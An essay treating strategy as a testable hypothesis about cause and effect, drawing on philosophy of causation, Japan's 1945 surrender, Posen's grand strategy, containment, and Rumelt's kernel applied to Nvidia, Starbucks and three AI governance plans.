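# Strategy as a testable claim about cause and effect

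## What a strategy claims about cause and effect

A strategy is a plan of action together with the reasons for expecting it to produce a stated outcome. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz limited the word to the use of battles to achieve the purpose of a war. People now also speak of the strategy of a company, a basketball team, or a student preparing for an exam.

A strategy can be tested because it rests on reasons for thinking that one thing will lead to another. Those reasons amount to a hypothesis about cause and effect, and events can count for or against it. The political scientist Barry Posen defines a state's grand strategy as its theory of how to cause its own security. In *Stuff Happens*, an article for military officers and policymakers, Hill and Gerras (2018) likewise start from the premise that there would be no point in making strategy if choices did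 not shape what comes later.

### Goals, plans and strategies

Take a student who wants an A in an exam. The A is her goal, and a goal by itself leaves open what she should do. Suppose she then writes in her diary that she will study for an hour before bed every night. That is a plan. She could carry it out to the letter, and so far it contains nothing that could turn out to be false. It becomes a strategy when she adds that the studying will get her the A, and why. Written out in full, it has four parts:

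*If I study for an hour every night (X), then I will get an A (Y), because going over the material repeatedly fixes it in memory (M), provided that the exam covers what we were taught and I am awake enough to take it in (C).*

M is the mechanism, the steps by which the action should lead to its effect. C is the set of conditions that must hold but that the action does not supply. The parts can fail separately. She might get her A because the exam was easy, in which case Y came true but M had little to do with it.

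The studying example comes from a philosophy article, *Strategy (Part I)*, which contrasts it with a plan for a lazy Sunday of brunch with friends and perhaps some writing. Nobody would call the Sunday plan a strategy. On the article's account, people need a strategy only when a goal looks achievable but not certain, so they don't need one to fetch a glass of water. Every strategy therefore carries some risk of failure, and it can fail in two different ways. The student may give up after three days, or she may study every night and still get a B, and only in the second case does she learn anything about whether nightly study works.

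Some management scholars object that a strategy can emerge without anyone planning it, when the pattern of a firm's actions turns out to serve some end. *Strategy (Part I)* allows for this by treating a strategy as a representation of actions that might secure an end, whether or not anybody adopts it. That seems right as an account of what the word means. But emergent strategies are awkward to test, because people who recognise a pattern only afterwards had no prediction from it to check.

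### Conditions and counterfactuals

The word "cause" covers several relations. A cause is *necessary* if the effect cannot occur without it, and *sufficient* if it can produce the effect alone. Oxygen is necessary for fire, but a fire also needs fuel and heat. A massive electric shock is sufficient for death, though people die in other ways too. Hill and Gerras, who give both examples, point out that "smoking causes cancer" usually means only that smoking greatly raises the risk, which is a weaker claim than either.

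Few strategies rely on an action that is sufficient on its own. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that the cause of an event, properly speaking, is the whole set of conditions that are together sufficient for it, including the absence of anything that would have prevented it. *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains this view in detail. In Mill's terms, studying is one member of the set, and the "provided that" clause lists as many of the others as the student has thought of. She claims that X is sufficient given C, but she need not claim that X is necessary, since there may be other ways to get an A.

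She does need to know what would happen if she did not study. If she would get the A anyway, her prediction will come true, but the studying will have been unnecessary. A statement about what would have happened had someone acted differently is a *counterfactual*, and an influential family of theories defines causation by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 analysis. Lewis wrote, "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference." In the simplest form of his analysis, an event *e* depends causally on an event *c* if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. For cases involving chance, Lewis loosened the condition to require only that the chance of *e* would have been much lower had *c* not occurred. Most strategies need only this looser version, because few people who propose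 one can guarantee the result.

Lewis also gave a rule for imagining the alternative, which is to keep the past as it was until just before the action, change the action, and let events run on from there. Under this rule, the student can't reason that, had she not studied, she must have been lazier all year and would have failed her other exams too. She still has to infer what would have happened if she hadn't studied, because she takes the exam once and sees only one result.

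Hill and Gerras separate three uses of causal knowledge. People *explain* when they trace the present back to its causes. They *predict* when they ask where present conditions will lead if nobody interferes. To *intervene*, they must work out how their own action would change the result. Each use is harder than the one before, and a mistake in explaining carries over into the other two. Successful prediction also does not guarantee successful intervention. A cock's crowing is a good predictor of dawn, for example, but silencing the cock does not delay the sunrise.

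A strategy is a claim about intervention, so its makers face the hardest of these tasks, along with two further obstacles. First, the present may allow more than one future, which Hill and Gerras call underdetermination. The Treaty of Versailles, for example, left Europe less stable after 1919 but did not make a second great war inevitable. Second, people adapt, so a rival who sees what the strategist is doing may change course, and a pattern that held for years then stops holding.

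### Four ways of looking for a cause

Hill and Gerras think many disagreements about causes are about which kind of cause matters. Their example is gun crime in the United States. One side says there would be no gun violence without guns, which makes guns a necessary cause. The other side replies that people do the killing, so guns are not a sufficient cause. Both statements can be true. To address such disagreements, Hill and Gerras suggest looking at any problem in four ways.

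*Regularity* is the search for patterns. If one thing usually comes before another, it may be the cause. With cheap data and computing, an analyst can find such patterns quickly, and they make good warning signs. But a correlation may be an accident, or both things may have a common cause. Patterns also come from the past, so they mislead when behaviour changes, as lenders' statistical models did when Americans began defaulting on their mortgages in record numbers in 2007 and 2008. A deeper problem is that one-off events offer no pattern to find. A meteor may well have killed the dinosaurs, but there is no series of similar extinctions to examine, and many strategies aim at events that will happen at most once.

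*Counterfactual* reasoning asks what would have changed had some factor been missing. Experiments and statistical methods can answer that with data. Where neither is possible, the analyst must use a thought experiment, which can suggest an answer but cannot settle it. The approach finds necessary causes, many of which are useless. For example, a rebellion requires people, but no government should remove its population to prevent one. The list of factors can also be endless. The Iraq War might not have happened without the attacks of September 2001, without the election of George W. Bush, or if the British had drawn different borders in the Middle East decades earlier.

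Looking for a *physical process* means tracing the chain that links cause to effect and finding a place to break it. For example, soldiers facing roadside bombs set off by mobile phone can jam the signal. Hill and Gerras think this way of thinking comes most naturally to the military, which is why it worries them. It draws attention to whatever lies closest to the effect and away from side effects elsewhere. It also misses causes that are absences. A naval doctor could have traced every process in a sailor's body without finding the cause of his scurvy, a lack of vitamin C.

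A *disposition* is a standing tendency that some event sets off. The forest burned because it was dry, whoever dropped the match. Some philosophers go further and think causation fundamentally consists of dispositions, a position that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists beside the regularity view. Dispositions appeal to strategists because people can reason about them before anything has happened, as anyone thinking about the causes of nuclear war has to do. The drawback is that "culture" or "personality" can be used to explain almost anything, and nobody can observe either directly.

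The response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak combined all four. The United Nations mission and its partners chose four lines of effort. Doctors searched patient records for treatments associated with survival, and gave fluids early because the disease killed by dehydration. Health workers traced contacts, reasoning that a person who never meets the infected will not catch the disease. Burial teams made funerals safe by keeping mourners from touching infectious fluids. Other teams worked to reduce the public distrust that led families to hide their sick. Hill and Gerras compare this distrust to dry fuel in a forest.

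The scheme is useful as a list of questions, and it maps fairly well onto the four-part form. A regularity is a reason to expect Y after X, a counterfactual comparison shows whether X made the difference, the physical process is the usual content of M, and much of C concerns dispositions. But the scheme provides no way to decide between the perspectives when they point to different causes, and Hill and Gerras concede that it does not explain their relative power.

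### Why Japan surrendered in 1945

Japan accepted the Allied terms in August 1945 while it still had about two and a half million equipped troops in its home islands. Hill and Gerras name five causes: defeat in Burma, the Soviet declaration of war and invasion of Manchuria, the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, shifts of power within the Japanese ruling circle, and the naval blockade. They hold that each was sufficient. If so, the surrender was *overdetermined*, meaning it had more than enough causes.

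The simple counterfactual test fails in cases of overdetermination. The surrender still happens if any one of the five is removed, so by that test none of them made a difference, which is absurd. Philosophers compare this to several assassins shooting the same victim at the same moment. Overdetermination differs from *preemption*, in which one assassin fires and a second, seeing this, holds back. There too the victim would have died either way, but an investigator can trace the death to one gun, which is impossible when the shots are simultaneous.

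Historians dispute whether each of the five causes was sufficient. In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, Hasegawa (2007) asks whether Japan would have surrendered before the American invasion of Kyushu, due on 1 November 1945, if some of the causes had been missing. He concludes that Japan would almost certainly have surrendered by then if the Soviets had entered the war and no atomic bombs had been dropped. He thinks the two bombs without Soviet entry would probably not have been enough, because the Japanese government still hoped that Moscow would mediate a peace. The main support for this is a telegram of 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, in which the foreign minister pressed the ambassador in Moscow to get a Soviet reply. The telegram is good evidence that one bomb had not changed policy within a day. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a third bomb or a seventh,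 for which Hasegawa admits he has no certain answer.

In *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, the historian Richard Frank separates the emperor's decision to surrender from the armed forces' obedience to it, because the two may have had different causes. To explain the emperor's decision, Frank stresses lost faith in the plan for defending the homeland, the destruction from conventional and atomic bombing, and fear of revolt at home. Soviet entry into the war mattered more to commanders overseas, who knew little about atomic weapons. The emperor's proclamations show a similar split. His broadcast to the public on 15 August mentioned the new bomb but not the Soviet Union, and his proclamation to soldiers and sailors two days later did the reverse. Hasegawa reads both as attempts to persuade, and therefore as poor evidence of why the emperor chose to surrender.

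Official investigators could not isolate a single cause of Japan's surrender either. *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), a report by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, drew on interviews with more than 700 Japanese officials. It says there is "little point" in crediting any one of the causes that had worked "jointly and cumulatively". It then names air supremacy as the major factor in the timing of the surrender, and gives the opinion that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or any planned invasion. Hasegawa, following the historian Barton Bernstein, finds that the Survey's evidence does not support this opinion. The argument continues. Overy (2025), writing for the eightieth anniversary of Hiroshima, thinks surrender that August was likely "bombs or not".

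The phrase "jointly and cumulatively" could mean that each cause was sufficient, so that removing one would have changed nothing, or that the causes worked only in combination, so that removing one would have prevented or delayed the surrender. What happened is compatible with either reading. This matters for judging strategies because the Americans had more than one. The US Navy wanted to win by blockade and bombardment, and the Army by invasion. Japan surrendered before the planned invasion, so believers in the blockade, in conventional bombing and in the atomic bomb could all claim the surrender as proof.

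Japan's strategy, Ketsu Go, fits the four-part form closely. As Frank describes it, if Japan inflicted enormous casualties on the first American landing, the United States would negotiate, because American morale was brittle, provided that the Americans invaded. The atomic bomb put that last condition in doubt. Prime Minister Suzuki Kantaro told American interrogators in December 1945 that the United States might have chosen not to invade once it had such a weapon. No invasion came, so nobody found out whether the rest of the claim was true.

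### What could count as evidence

A strategy is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it as stated. A strategy predicts anything observable only when combined with *auxiliary assumptions*, such as that people carried out the plan properly, so no observation counts against the strategy on its own. When a prediction fails, the strategy's defenders can blame one of those assumptions instead.

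Several kinds of evidence can still help test the claim. A historian can study a single case closely and look for the mechanism. Statistical comparisons show whether X and Y go together across many cases. They come closer to showing what would have happened without the action when they use a natural experiment, in which chance or an arbitrary rule, rather than the strategist, decided who received the action. In a controlled experiment, the researcher assigns the action at random. Forecasts written down early enough show whether people who hold a theory can use it to predict what will happen. And where an organisation has pursued its strategy in public, as some AI developers have, outsiders can compare what followed with what its leaders predicted.

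## Posen's definition of grand strategy and the idea of a theory of success

Barry Posen defined grand strategy in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a book about how France, Britain and Germany prepared their armed forces between the world wars. He described it as a chain of political and military means and ends, "a state's theory about how it can best 'cause' security for itself".

Lissner (2018) points out in *What Is Grand Strategy?* that nearly every major recent study of the subject cites either this definition or one by the historian Paul Kennedy. Kennedy's definition centers on the capacity of a nation's leaders to bring together all its resources, military and otherwise, in its long-term interests. Lissner thinks the two definitions are compatible, and for most purposes they are. But a grand strategy can be false only under Posen's definition, because he treats it as a theory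 and Kennedy treats it as a capacity, which leaders can only have more or less of.

The quotation marks around "cause" probably signal caution. A state's security depends partly on what other states choose to do, and a government can do everything sensible and still be invaded. So "cause" can mean only that the strategy makes security more likely than it would otherwise be, which is the looser sense that David Lewis allowed for cases involving chance. The marks don't seem to express doubt about the idea itself, since Posen (2008) used *produce*, without quotation marks, when he restated the definition in *A Grand Strategy of Restraint*.

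He also said that such a theory must include a ranking of the threats to the state, political and military remedies for them, and an explanation of why and how the remedies would work. States do not always write all this down, but Posen thinks they should, partly because a clearly stated grand strategy allows people to evaluate the policy afterwards.

The outcome is harder to define. Posen's definition of security includes sovereignty, safety, territorial integrity and "power position", a state's strength relative to others, which he describes as the means to the other three. Avey, Markowitz and Reardon (2018), in *Disentangling Grand Strategy*, object that this makes economic strength both a means and an end. If a strategy keeps Americans safe for twenty years but leaves the country poorer relative to its rivals, whether it worked depends on whether relative wealth was part of the goal,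 and someone has to decide that beforehand.

### Restraint and liberal hegemony

Posen has used the definition mainly to argue about American policy. He wants the United States to adopt a grand strategy of *restraint*, with fewer commitments to allies, fewer troops abroad and rarer use of force. He opposes the strategy he thinks both American parties have favoured since the Cold War, in which the United States keeps a very large military lead, manages security in every important region and tries to make other societies more like its own. He called this strategy activism in 2008, but the name *liberal hegemony* has since become more common. McCallion (2024) uses it in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for Defense Priorities, a think tank that advocates restraint.

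Both sides want Americans to be safe, but they disagree about how other countries behave when one country is much stronger than the rest. Posen is a realist, meaning that he sees states as having no government above them and having to protect themselves. He expects states to *balance* against one that seems greedy for power, by arming or finding allies, and to *free-ride* on one willing to defend them. He adds that nationalism makes foreign populations hard to govern and nuclear powers are impossible to conquer.

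Supporters of American hegemony start from *hegemonic stability theory*, which holds that a dominant state can keep the peace by providing security that others would not provide for themselves. They think that balancing against such a strong state is not feasible and that most states therefore *bandwagon*, or side with it. Avey and colleagues divide these supporters into three schools, which share this starting point but disagree about international institutions and how hard to promote democracy.

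The two sets of premises lead to different predictions, which the table takes from Posen and from Avey and colleagues.

| | Restraint | Liberal hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| Response to American dominance | Capable states arm, ally with one another and obstruct American policy | Most states side with the United States |
| Allies under American protection | They spend too little on defence, and some take reckless risks | The United States gains influence over them and can hold them back |
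| A region after American troops leave | Local powers balance one another | Local balancing fails, arms races follow, and a war may draw the United States back in |
| Nuclear weapons | American pressure drives hostile states to seek them, but their spread can deter war | American guarantees keep allies from seeking them, and their spread makes accidents and escalation likelier |
| Terrorism | American ground troops often create more terrorists than they kill | Troops abroad are a minor cause, so the threat would outlast their withdrawal |
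| Changing other societies | Nationalists resist, often violently | Where democracy takes hold, states become more peaceful and friendlier (a view that two of the three schools stress) |

Evidence on some rows could not settle which strategy is best. Avey and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their example. If American forces abroad provoke more rivals to seek nuclear weapons than they dissuade allies from seeking them, that supports restraint and undermines the alternatives. But if American troops left a region and former allies then built nuclear weapons, an advocate of restraint could accept this on the grounds that nuclear-armed neighbours deter one another. The dispute would then be about whether nuclear weapons make a region more stable, which a count of new nuclear states cannot settle.

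Posen's own evidence has a related weakness. In 2008 he observed that the European Union was building up its ability to run military operations without the United States, while many of its member states were underinvesting in their armed forces. He called this paradoxical, but his premises can explain both, since the buildup looks like a hedge against American policy and the underinvestment looks like free-riding. The theory would have fitted whether European governments spent more on defence or less. Posen did predict that such reactions would slowly increase the burden of American activism and make other states less willing to share it. A sharper test would have required him to name which states would balance and which would free-ride, and by when.

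### Containment as a hypothesis

Containment was the American policy of stopping the Soviet Union from extending its power, and the causal claim behind it is easier to isolate. Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, traces the strategy to a judgement by the diplomat George Kennan that the Soviet Union would decay from within. Kennan, writing anonymously in *Foreign Affairs* in 1947, expected that steady resistance from the West would lead to either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power. In the four-part form used for the student's exam, his claim reads roughly like this:

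*If the United States and its allies block Soviet expansion (X), then Soviet power will break up or mellow (Y), because a system with deep internal faults cannot endure constant frustration abroad (M), provided that the West stays united and avoids a general war (C).*

Several outcomes would have counted against this. The Soviet economy might have flourished while expansion was blocked, with citizens growing more loyal each generation. Or the leaders, unable to expand anywhere, might have become more aggressive and gambled on war. The claim would also have failed, for a different reason, if the Soviet Union had expanded freely for decades and collapsed anyway, since blocking it would then have been unnecessary.

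Kennan was less clear about timing. He asked readers to suppose that the West held firm for ten to fifteen years, but he set no deadline for the result. When the Soviet Union still existed in the mid-1960s, a critic could have called the theory wrong and a supporter could have asked for more time. Without a deadline, nobody could have shown who was right.

The mechanism is also ambiguous. Hoffman describes the decay that Kennan foresaw as "ineluctable", or inescapable. Containment may only have protected the West while the Soviet Union decayed on its own, or it may have sped up the decay by frustrating the Soviet Union abroad. These hypotheses lead to different predictions about how long a Soviet Union that was free to expand would have lasted. The break-up in 1991 is compatible with both, and how much credit containment deserves for it remains open to argument.

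### Plans as theories

The strategist Colin Gray applied the same idea to military planning in general. "A plan is a theory specifying how a particular goal might be secured," he wrote in 2009, in a passage that Hoffman quotes. Gray reasoned that until events unfold, the planner and the commander are acting only on a theory of success. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who served on the National Security Council staff, extends the idea to all policy choices. Avey and colleagues quote his remark that "every policy choice is a prediction" that if we do X, then Y will or will not happen.

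Many American officers had learned a different definition. Arthur Lykke, who taught at the US Army War College, wrote in 1989 that strategy equals ends (objectives) plus ways (courses of action) plus means (resources). He pictured these as the legs of a stool that would tilt if they were out of balance. According to *Western strategy's two logics* (Milevski, 2019), the formula became one of the dominant models in the field.

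In *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy* (2016), Meiser called the formula a crutch. He argued that it turns strategy into a planning exercise based on resources. Officers can match the forces they have to the goals they have been given without explaining why using those forces would achieve the goals. Meiser proposed defining strategy as a theory of success, so that strategists would have to give that explanation.

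Hoffman adopted the phrase and separated it from a theory of victory, which is about defeating an opponent. He thinks the United States arguably had a narrow theory of victory for Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, but no theory of how beating the enemy's forces would lead to the political result it wanted. During the Iraq War, General David Petraeus asked, "Tell me how this ends." Hoffman would rather strategists ask, "How and why does this work?" His question is more useful for testing a strategy because the answer has to include a mechanism that someone can check, whereas Petraeus's could be answered by just describing the desired ending.

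### Theories of failure

The term "theory of success" spread, though perhaps without the habit of thought behind it. In *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, Meiser (2024) reports that people told him the term had become another buzzword in defence planning. He responded with a three-part method.

It begins with a *theory of the challenge*, a causal account of the problem. Richard Rumelt and others call this step the diagnosis. The strategist draws this account as a diagram, with arrows running from root causes through more immediate causes to the challenge, and then to its harmful effects. Meiser likes diagrams because drawing an arrow commits the strategist to a causal claim, whereas a writer can merely hint at one in prose.

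The diagram also shows where a strategist could act. For terrorism after 2001, Meiser places economic and political dysfunction in the Middle East among the suspected root causes, and he thinks the wish to remove such causes partly inspired the invasion of Iraq. President Obama's drone strikes aimed instead at an effect, the armed groups that had grown out of a wider militant movement. Others proposed breaking a link in the diagram by targeting the regional groups that connected local fighters to supporters around the world. Changing a root cause could bring the largest results, but it is hard to do, and Meiser regards Iraq as a cautionary tale.

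The strategy itself is the *theory of success*. It specifies what people will do, what goal this should achieve, and why we should expect those actions to achieve it. Meiser also asks for at least one *theory of failure*, a causal account of how the same actions could go wrong. The effect might be weaker than the strategist expects, or the actions might lead to something else.

Meiser's example is the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. As he reconstructs it, the Biden administration's theory of success was that a rapid withdrawal would keep American casualties low and would not immediately destabilise the country. One theory of failure was that a rapid withdrawal would cause instability and the quick collapse of the Afghan forces. Meiser argues that if officials had worked through this possibility, they could have decided in advance whether to respond by slowing the withdrawal,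 giving the Afghan forces more support, or speeding up the evacuation. They might also have concluded that failure was at least as likely as success, and reconsidered the approach.

Paired theories of this kind are better for testing than a single prediction. Both start from the same action, but one predicts a stable government in the following weeks and the other predicts a collapse, so what happens next favours one over the other.

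The Afghan case is weaker as evidence that the method would have helped. Meiser wrote it up in 2024, after the government in Kabul had fallen, when it was easy to pick out the right theory of failure. He also assumes that officials had not considered the possibility, but gives no evidence about their deliberations. Officials who did the exercise beforehand would have produced several theories of failure, most of which would never have come true, and would still have had to judge which to prepare for.

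### Patterns, resources and opponents

Scholars disagree about whether a grand strategy is something leaders believe in advance. Silove (2018), in *Beyond the Buzzword*, found that they use the term in three ways. *Grand plans* are deliberate, detailed statements of a state's long-term goals and how to reach them. *Grand principles* are broader ideas that guide policy. *Grand behaviour* is a lasting pattern in what a state does. In this last usage, "the pattern is itself the grand strategy" (Silove, quoted in Roland, 2018, *Article Review 93*), and scholars may ignore whether anybody intended it. An unintended pattern is as hard to test as a firm's emergent strategy, because nobody predicted anything from it.

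One reply is that the theory exists even when nobody has written it down. McCallion borrows the strategist Edward Luttwak's line that all states have a grand strategy "whether they know it or not", and argues that policymakers' shared assumptions add up to a general causal theory about security. *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane* (2016) defines grand strategy as both long-term behaviour and the idea that ties government planning together.

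McCallion is probably right that unwritten theories exist, but they are hard to test. An analyst who infers a state's theory from its behaviour will find one that fits that behaviour, and several different theories may fit equally well. Documents help because a historian can use them to compare what officials expected with what they went on to do. Lissner notes that the United States in the early Cold War had a principle (containment), a plan (the policy paper NSC-68) and matching behaviour (the Korean War and the defence budgets).

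Some realists doubt that leaders' theories have any influence of their own. Lissner takes John Mearsheimer to hold that the distribution of power between states determines their grand strategies, in which case it hardly matters whether leaders' theories are true. Lissner replies that such accounts explain very little. A great power facing a rising challenger may start a preventive war, cooperate with the challenger or retrench, and the distribution of power alone does not let us predict which. Leaders' beliefs about what will work are one plausible reason that states choose differently.

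People absorbed in causal theories may also forget about resources. Hoffman agrees with Meiser that the causal logic had gone missing, but he thinks Meiser overcorrects, because a plan still needs forces and money. Meiser partly answers this in later work. He accepts that strategists sometimes lack the resources to carry out a plan, but he believes the real source of risk is almost always a mistake about what the actions will cause.

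Hoffman has a point, at least about testing. Posen estimated in 2008 that the United States could not keep more than about a third of its professional ground forces in combat without damaging recruitment, retention and training. He also estimated that roughly half of American forces were then deployed. Someone explaining the troubles in Iraq could therefore blame either the theory that outsiders can build a democracy by force or the shortage of troops. If the strategy had specified how many troops it needed, and for how long, it would have been clearer whether anyone had really tried it.

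Milevski objects that Lykke's formula leaves out the enemy. War, he argues, is both instrumental, because each side fights for a purpose, and adversarial, because each side is trying to stop the other. Lykke's formula covers only the purpose, as does one of Gray's own definitions, in which strategy is the use and threat of force for the ends of policy. In Milevski's view, a strategist who leaves out the enemy may pick a plausible tool but will have no idea whether it will work.

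Milevski's criticism also applies to a bare "if X, then Y", although he was not writing about Meiser's theory of success. One example is President Eisenhower's "New Look" strategy of 1953, which relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation to deter challenges large and small at a lower cost. Hoffman finds the strategy's link between cause and effect blurry and complains that it "denied the adversary any real vote". Posen's theories are less open to this criticism because they are mostly about how other states react.

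Including the opponent makes a strategy harder to test. For Milevski, the decision to adopt a strategy is only the first input into a long process of performance and adaptation, in which each side keeps responding to the other. By the time there is a result, the strategist may have revised the plan several times, and the result will be evidence about the latest version more than the original.

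## Rumelt's kernel and the signs of bad strategy, applied to AI plans

Posen starts from an outcome, security, and asks how a state could cause it, while Richard Rumelt, a business professor at UCLA, starts from the obstacle. In *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011), he describes a strategy as a cohesive response to an important challenge and argues that every good strategy has the same core, or *kernel*. The kernel consists of a *diagnosis* that explains the challenge, a *guiding policy* that sets the overall approach to it, and *coherent actions*, the coordinated steps that carry out the policy.

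### Nvidia and the missing "because"

Rumelt illustrates the kernel with the chip-maker Nvidia in *The perils of bad strategy*, an article for McKinsey Quarterly. Nvidia's first product, an add-in board for personal computers, failed commercially. In 1995 a rival start-up, 3Dfx Interactive, took the lead in 3-D graphics chips for gamers, and there were rumours that Intel might enter the market.

Rumelt states Nvidia's diagnosis as "We are losing the performance race." The guiding policy was to release a better chip every six months instead of the industry's usual eighteen. To make that possible, Nvidia set up three development teams on overlapping schedules and invested heavily in simulation, which helped it avoid delays in making the chips. It also gradually took back control of the drivers, the software that lets a computer use the chip, from the companies that made the boards.

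None of these three parts, as worded, explains why faster releases would win. Rumelt puts the explanation in a separate sentence, as the "key insight" of Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang. 3-D graphics was advancing so quickly that a shorter cycle would make a critical difference. A firm that releases a chip every eighteen months is selling, on average, a nine-month-old product, while a firm on a six-month cycle is selling a three-month-old one. In the four-part form used for the student's exam, the claim is:

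*If Nvidia releases a new chip every six months (X), then it will lead the market for 3-D graphics (Y), because the technology improves so fast that the newest chip is usually the best (M), provided that buyers choose on performance and rivals cannot match the pace (C).*

So the main causal claim links the diagnosis to the guiding policy, and a strategist can fill in all three parts of the kernel without stating it. The actions depend on a smaller claim, that overlapping teams and better simulation would make a six-month cycle possible. Nvidia could have been right about that and still lost if gamers had cared mostly about price.

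Intel introduced a 3-D chip in 1998, failed to keep pace and left the business a year later. 3Dfx's creditors began bankruptcy proceedings against it in 2000. Intel's exit is the better evidence for the mechanism, because Intel was an industry giant and, on Rumelt's account, fell behind on what Nvidia's strategy depended on. But Rumelt picked the case knowing how it ended, and his book also discusses other things that helped Nvidia, such as having Dell as a powerful buyer.

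### Howard Schultz's first guess

In *Becoming a Strategist (Part 1)*, Rumelt calls a strategy "not a plan but a hypothesis" about how to get past an obstacle, beat a competitor or take advantage of a change. By a plan he means only a schedule of tasks, with the money and logistics to support them. In his book's chapter on the science of strategy, he argues that deduction is enough only for people who already know everything worth knowing, and that everyone else has to guess and find out. *The Science of Strategy* (2012), a blog post that follows the chapter closely, adds that knowledge open to all competitors is rarely decisive. The most valuable knowledge is therefore what an organisation learns from its own attempts, and in that sense carrying out a new strategy is an experiment.

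Rumelt's example of a scientist in business is Howard Schultz, who built Starbucks into a global chain. When Schultz visited Milan in 1983, Starbucks was a small Seattle company that sold coffee beans. Two things he saw there did not fit what he knew. Expensive, high-quality coffee was a niche product in Seattle, but in Milan everyone drank it. Americans also expected fast food to be cheap and served in plastic surroundings, whereas Milan's espresso bars were fast, expensive and sociable. *Anomalies II* (2012), a post on the same blog, describes Schultz's hypothesis that he could re-create the Italian espresso experience in America and that the public would embrace it.

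He copied Milan closely, with a stand-up bar, opera music and baristas in bow ties. The historian Nancy Koehn, interviewed for The World's *What happened to the opera music at Starbucks?* (2016), says that people liked the coffee but not the trappings. The Open University's *Can Starbucks sell coffee to the Italians?* (2016) reports that they also had little interest in espresso. They wanted larger drinks that they could linger over or take away. Schultz brought in sofas and jazz, added milky drinks and syrups, and soon sold a small cappuccino twice the size of the Italian one. By 2001 Starbucks had 4,700 outlets and revenue of $2.6 billion, according to *The Process of Learning* (2012), another of the blog's posts on the chapter.

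Whether Schultz's hypothesis was false depends on how one words it. Americans did not want an Italian espresso bar, but many would pay several times the old price for better coffee in a pleasant room, which was arguably the more important half of what he had noticed in Milan. Rumelt says the original hypothesis had vanished after hundreds of revisions. If so, the company's success is good evidence that Schultz knew how to revise his hypothesis, but weaker evidence that the original was right.

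Researchers have since tested this way of working in experiments with start-up founders, but it may not carry over to governments. A wrong guess about music does a café little harm, and the owner soon finds out. A government may get only one attempt at a treaty, and the attempt changes the situation, so nobody can try the alternative under the same conditions.

### Four signs of bad strategy

Rumelt coined the term *bad strategy* in 2007, at a Washington seminar on national security, and later condensed its signs to four.

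*Fluff* is a restatement of the obvious in impressive language. A large retail bank described its fundamental strategy in internal memos as "customer-centric intermediation". Intermediation means taking deposits and lending them out. Rumelt found nothing especially customer-centred in the bank's policies, so he concluded that its strategy was just to be a bank.

*Failure to face the challenge* means leaving out the main obstacle. In 1979 planners at International Harvester, which made farm equipment and trucks, produced a plan projecting that the company's share of the farm-equipment market would rise from 16 to 20 per cent and that profit would recover immediately. They did not mention that the factories were grossly inefficient, or that the company had what Rumelt calls the worst labour relations in American industry. After a six-month strike, the company quickly began to collapse.

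Some leaders *mistake goals for strategy*. The head of a graphic-arts company, whom Rumelt calls Chad Logan, wanted revenue to grow by 20 per cent a year with a profit margin of at least 20 per cent. When Rumelt asked what would have to happen for that to be realistic, Logan talked about the will to win.

*Bad strategic objectives* come in two forms. A "dog's dinner" is a long list of everything anyone at the planning meeting wanted. One small city in the Pacific Northwest had 47 strategies and 178 action items, and action item 122 was "create a strategic plan". A "blue-sky" objective restates the desired result or is as hard to achieve as the original problem.

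Each fault also makes a strategy harder to test. Fluff is compatible with almost any result. Logan specified an outcome but no action to bring it about. Harvester's planners specified both, but no mechanism for getting past the obstacle they had ignored. If a city carries out 178 actions and things improve, nobody can tell which ones helped.

### Three plans for advanced AI

The same questions apply to plans for AI, including three published plans with very different outlooks. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, contains more than ninety policy actions meant to keep the United States ahead. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree while Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)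 lists the compact's four proposed "guardrails". Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, drafted the most restrictive of the three plans, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task.

None of the plans' authors put their reasoning in the four-part form, so the mechanisms and conditions in the table are reconstructions.

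| | AI Action Plan | Manchester Compact | Halt to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | America is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" | "The world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", at which AI can improve itself without human direction | "Premature development of artificial superintelligence" risks catastrophe, including human extinction |
| Actions (X) | Cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres and power, export American AI to allies, keep advanced chips from adversaries | Agree international standards on human control, disclosure of risks and independent checks | Cap the computing power used to train AI, track AI chips, ban research that leads towards superintelligence |
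| Outcome (Y) | America sets global standards and gains economic and military benefits | Humans keep control of AI | Nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe to do so |
| Mechanism (M) | Companies build fastest when government clears the way, and the largest AI ecosystem wins | Developers who face disclosure rules and outside checks catch dangerous systems in time | Training needs many specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor |
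| Conditions (C) | The lead lasts, and Americans can control what they build | The United States and China take part, and checkers can recognise a dangerous system | The United States and China sign, and small amounts of computing power do not become enough |

The Action Plan is strongest on action, since many of its items give a particular agency a concrete task. It also contains a good smaller diagnosis, that one bottleneck is "the limited and slow adoption of AI" in large organisations. Here the Action Plan comes close to a complete kernel, because it traces the slow adoption to distrust, complicated rules and a lack of clear standards, and proposes places where companies could test AI tools under lighter regulation.

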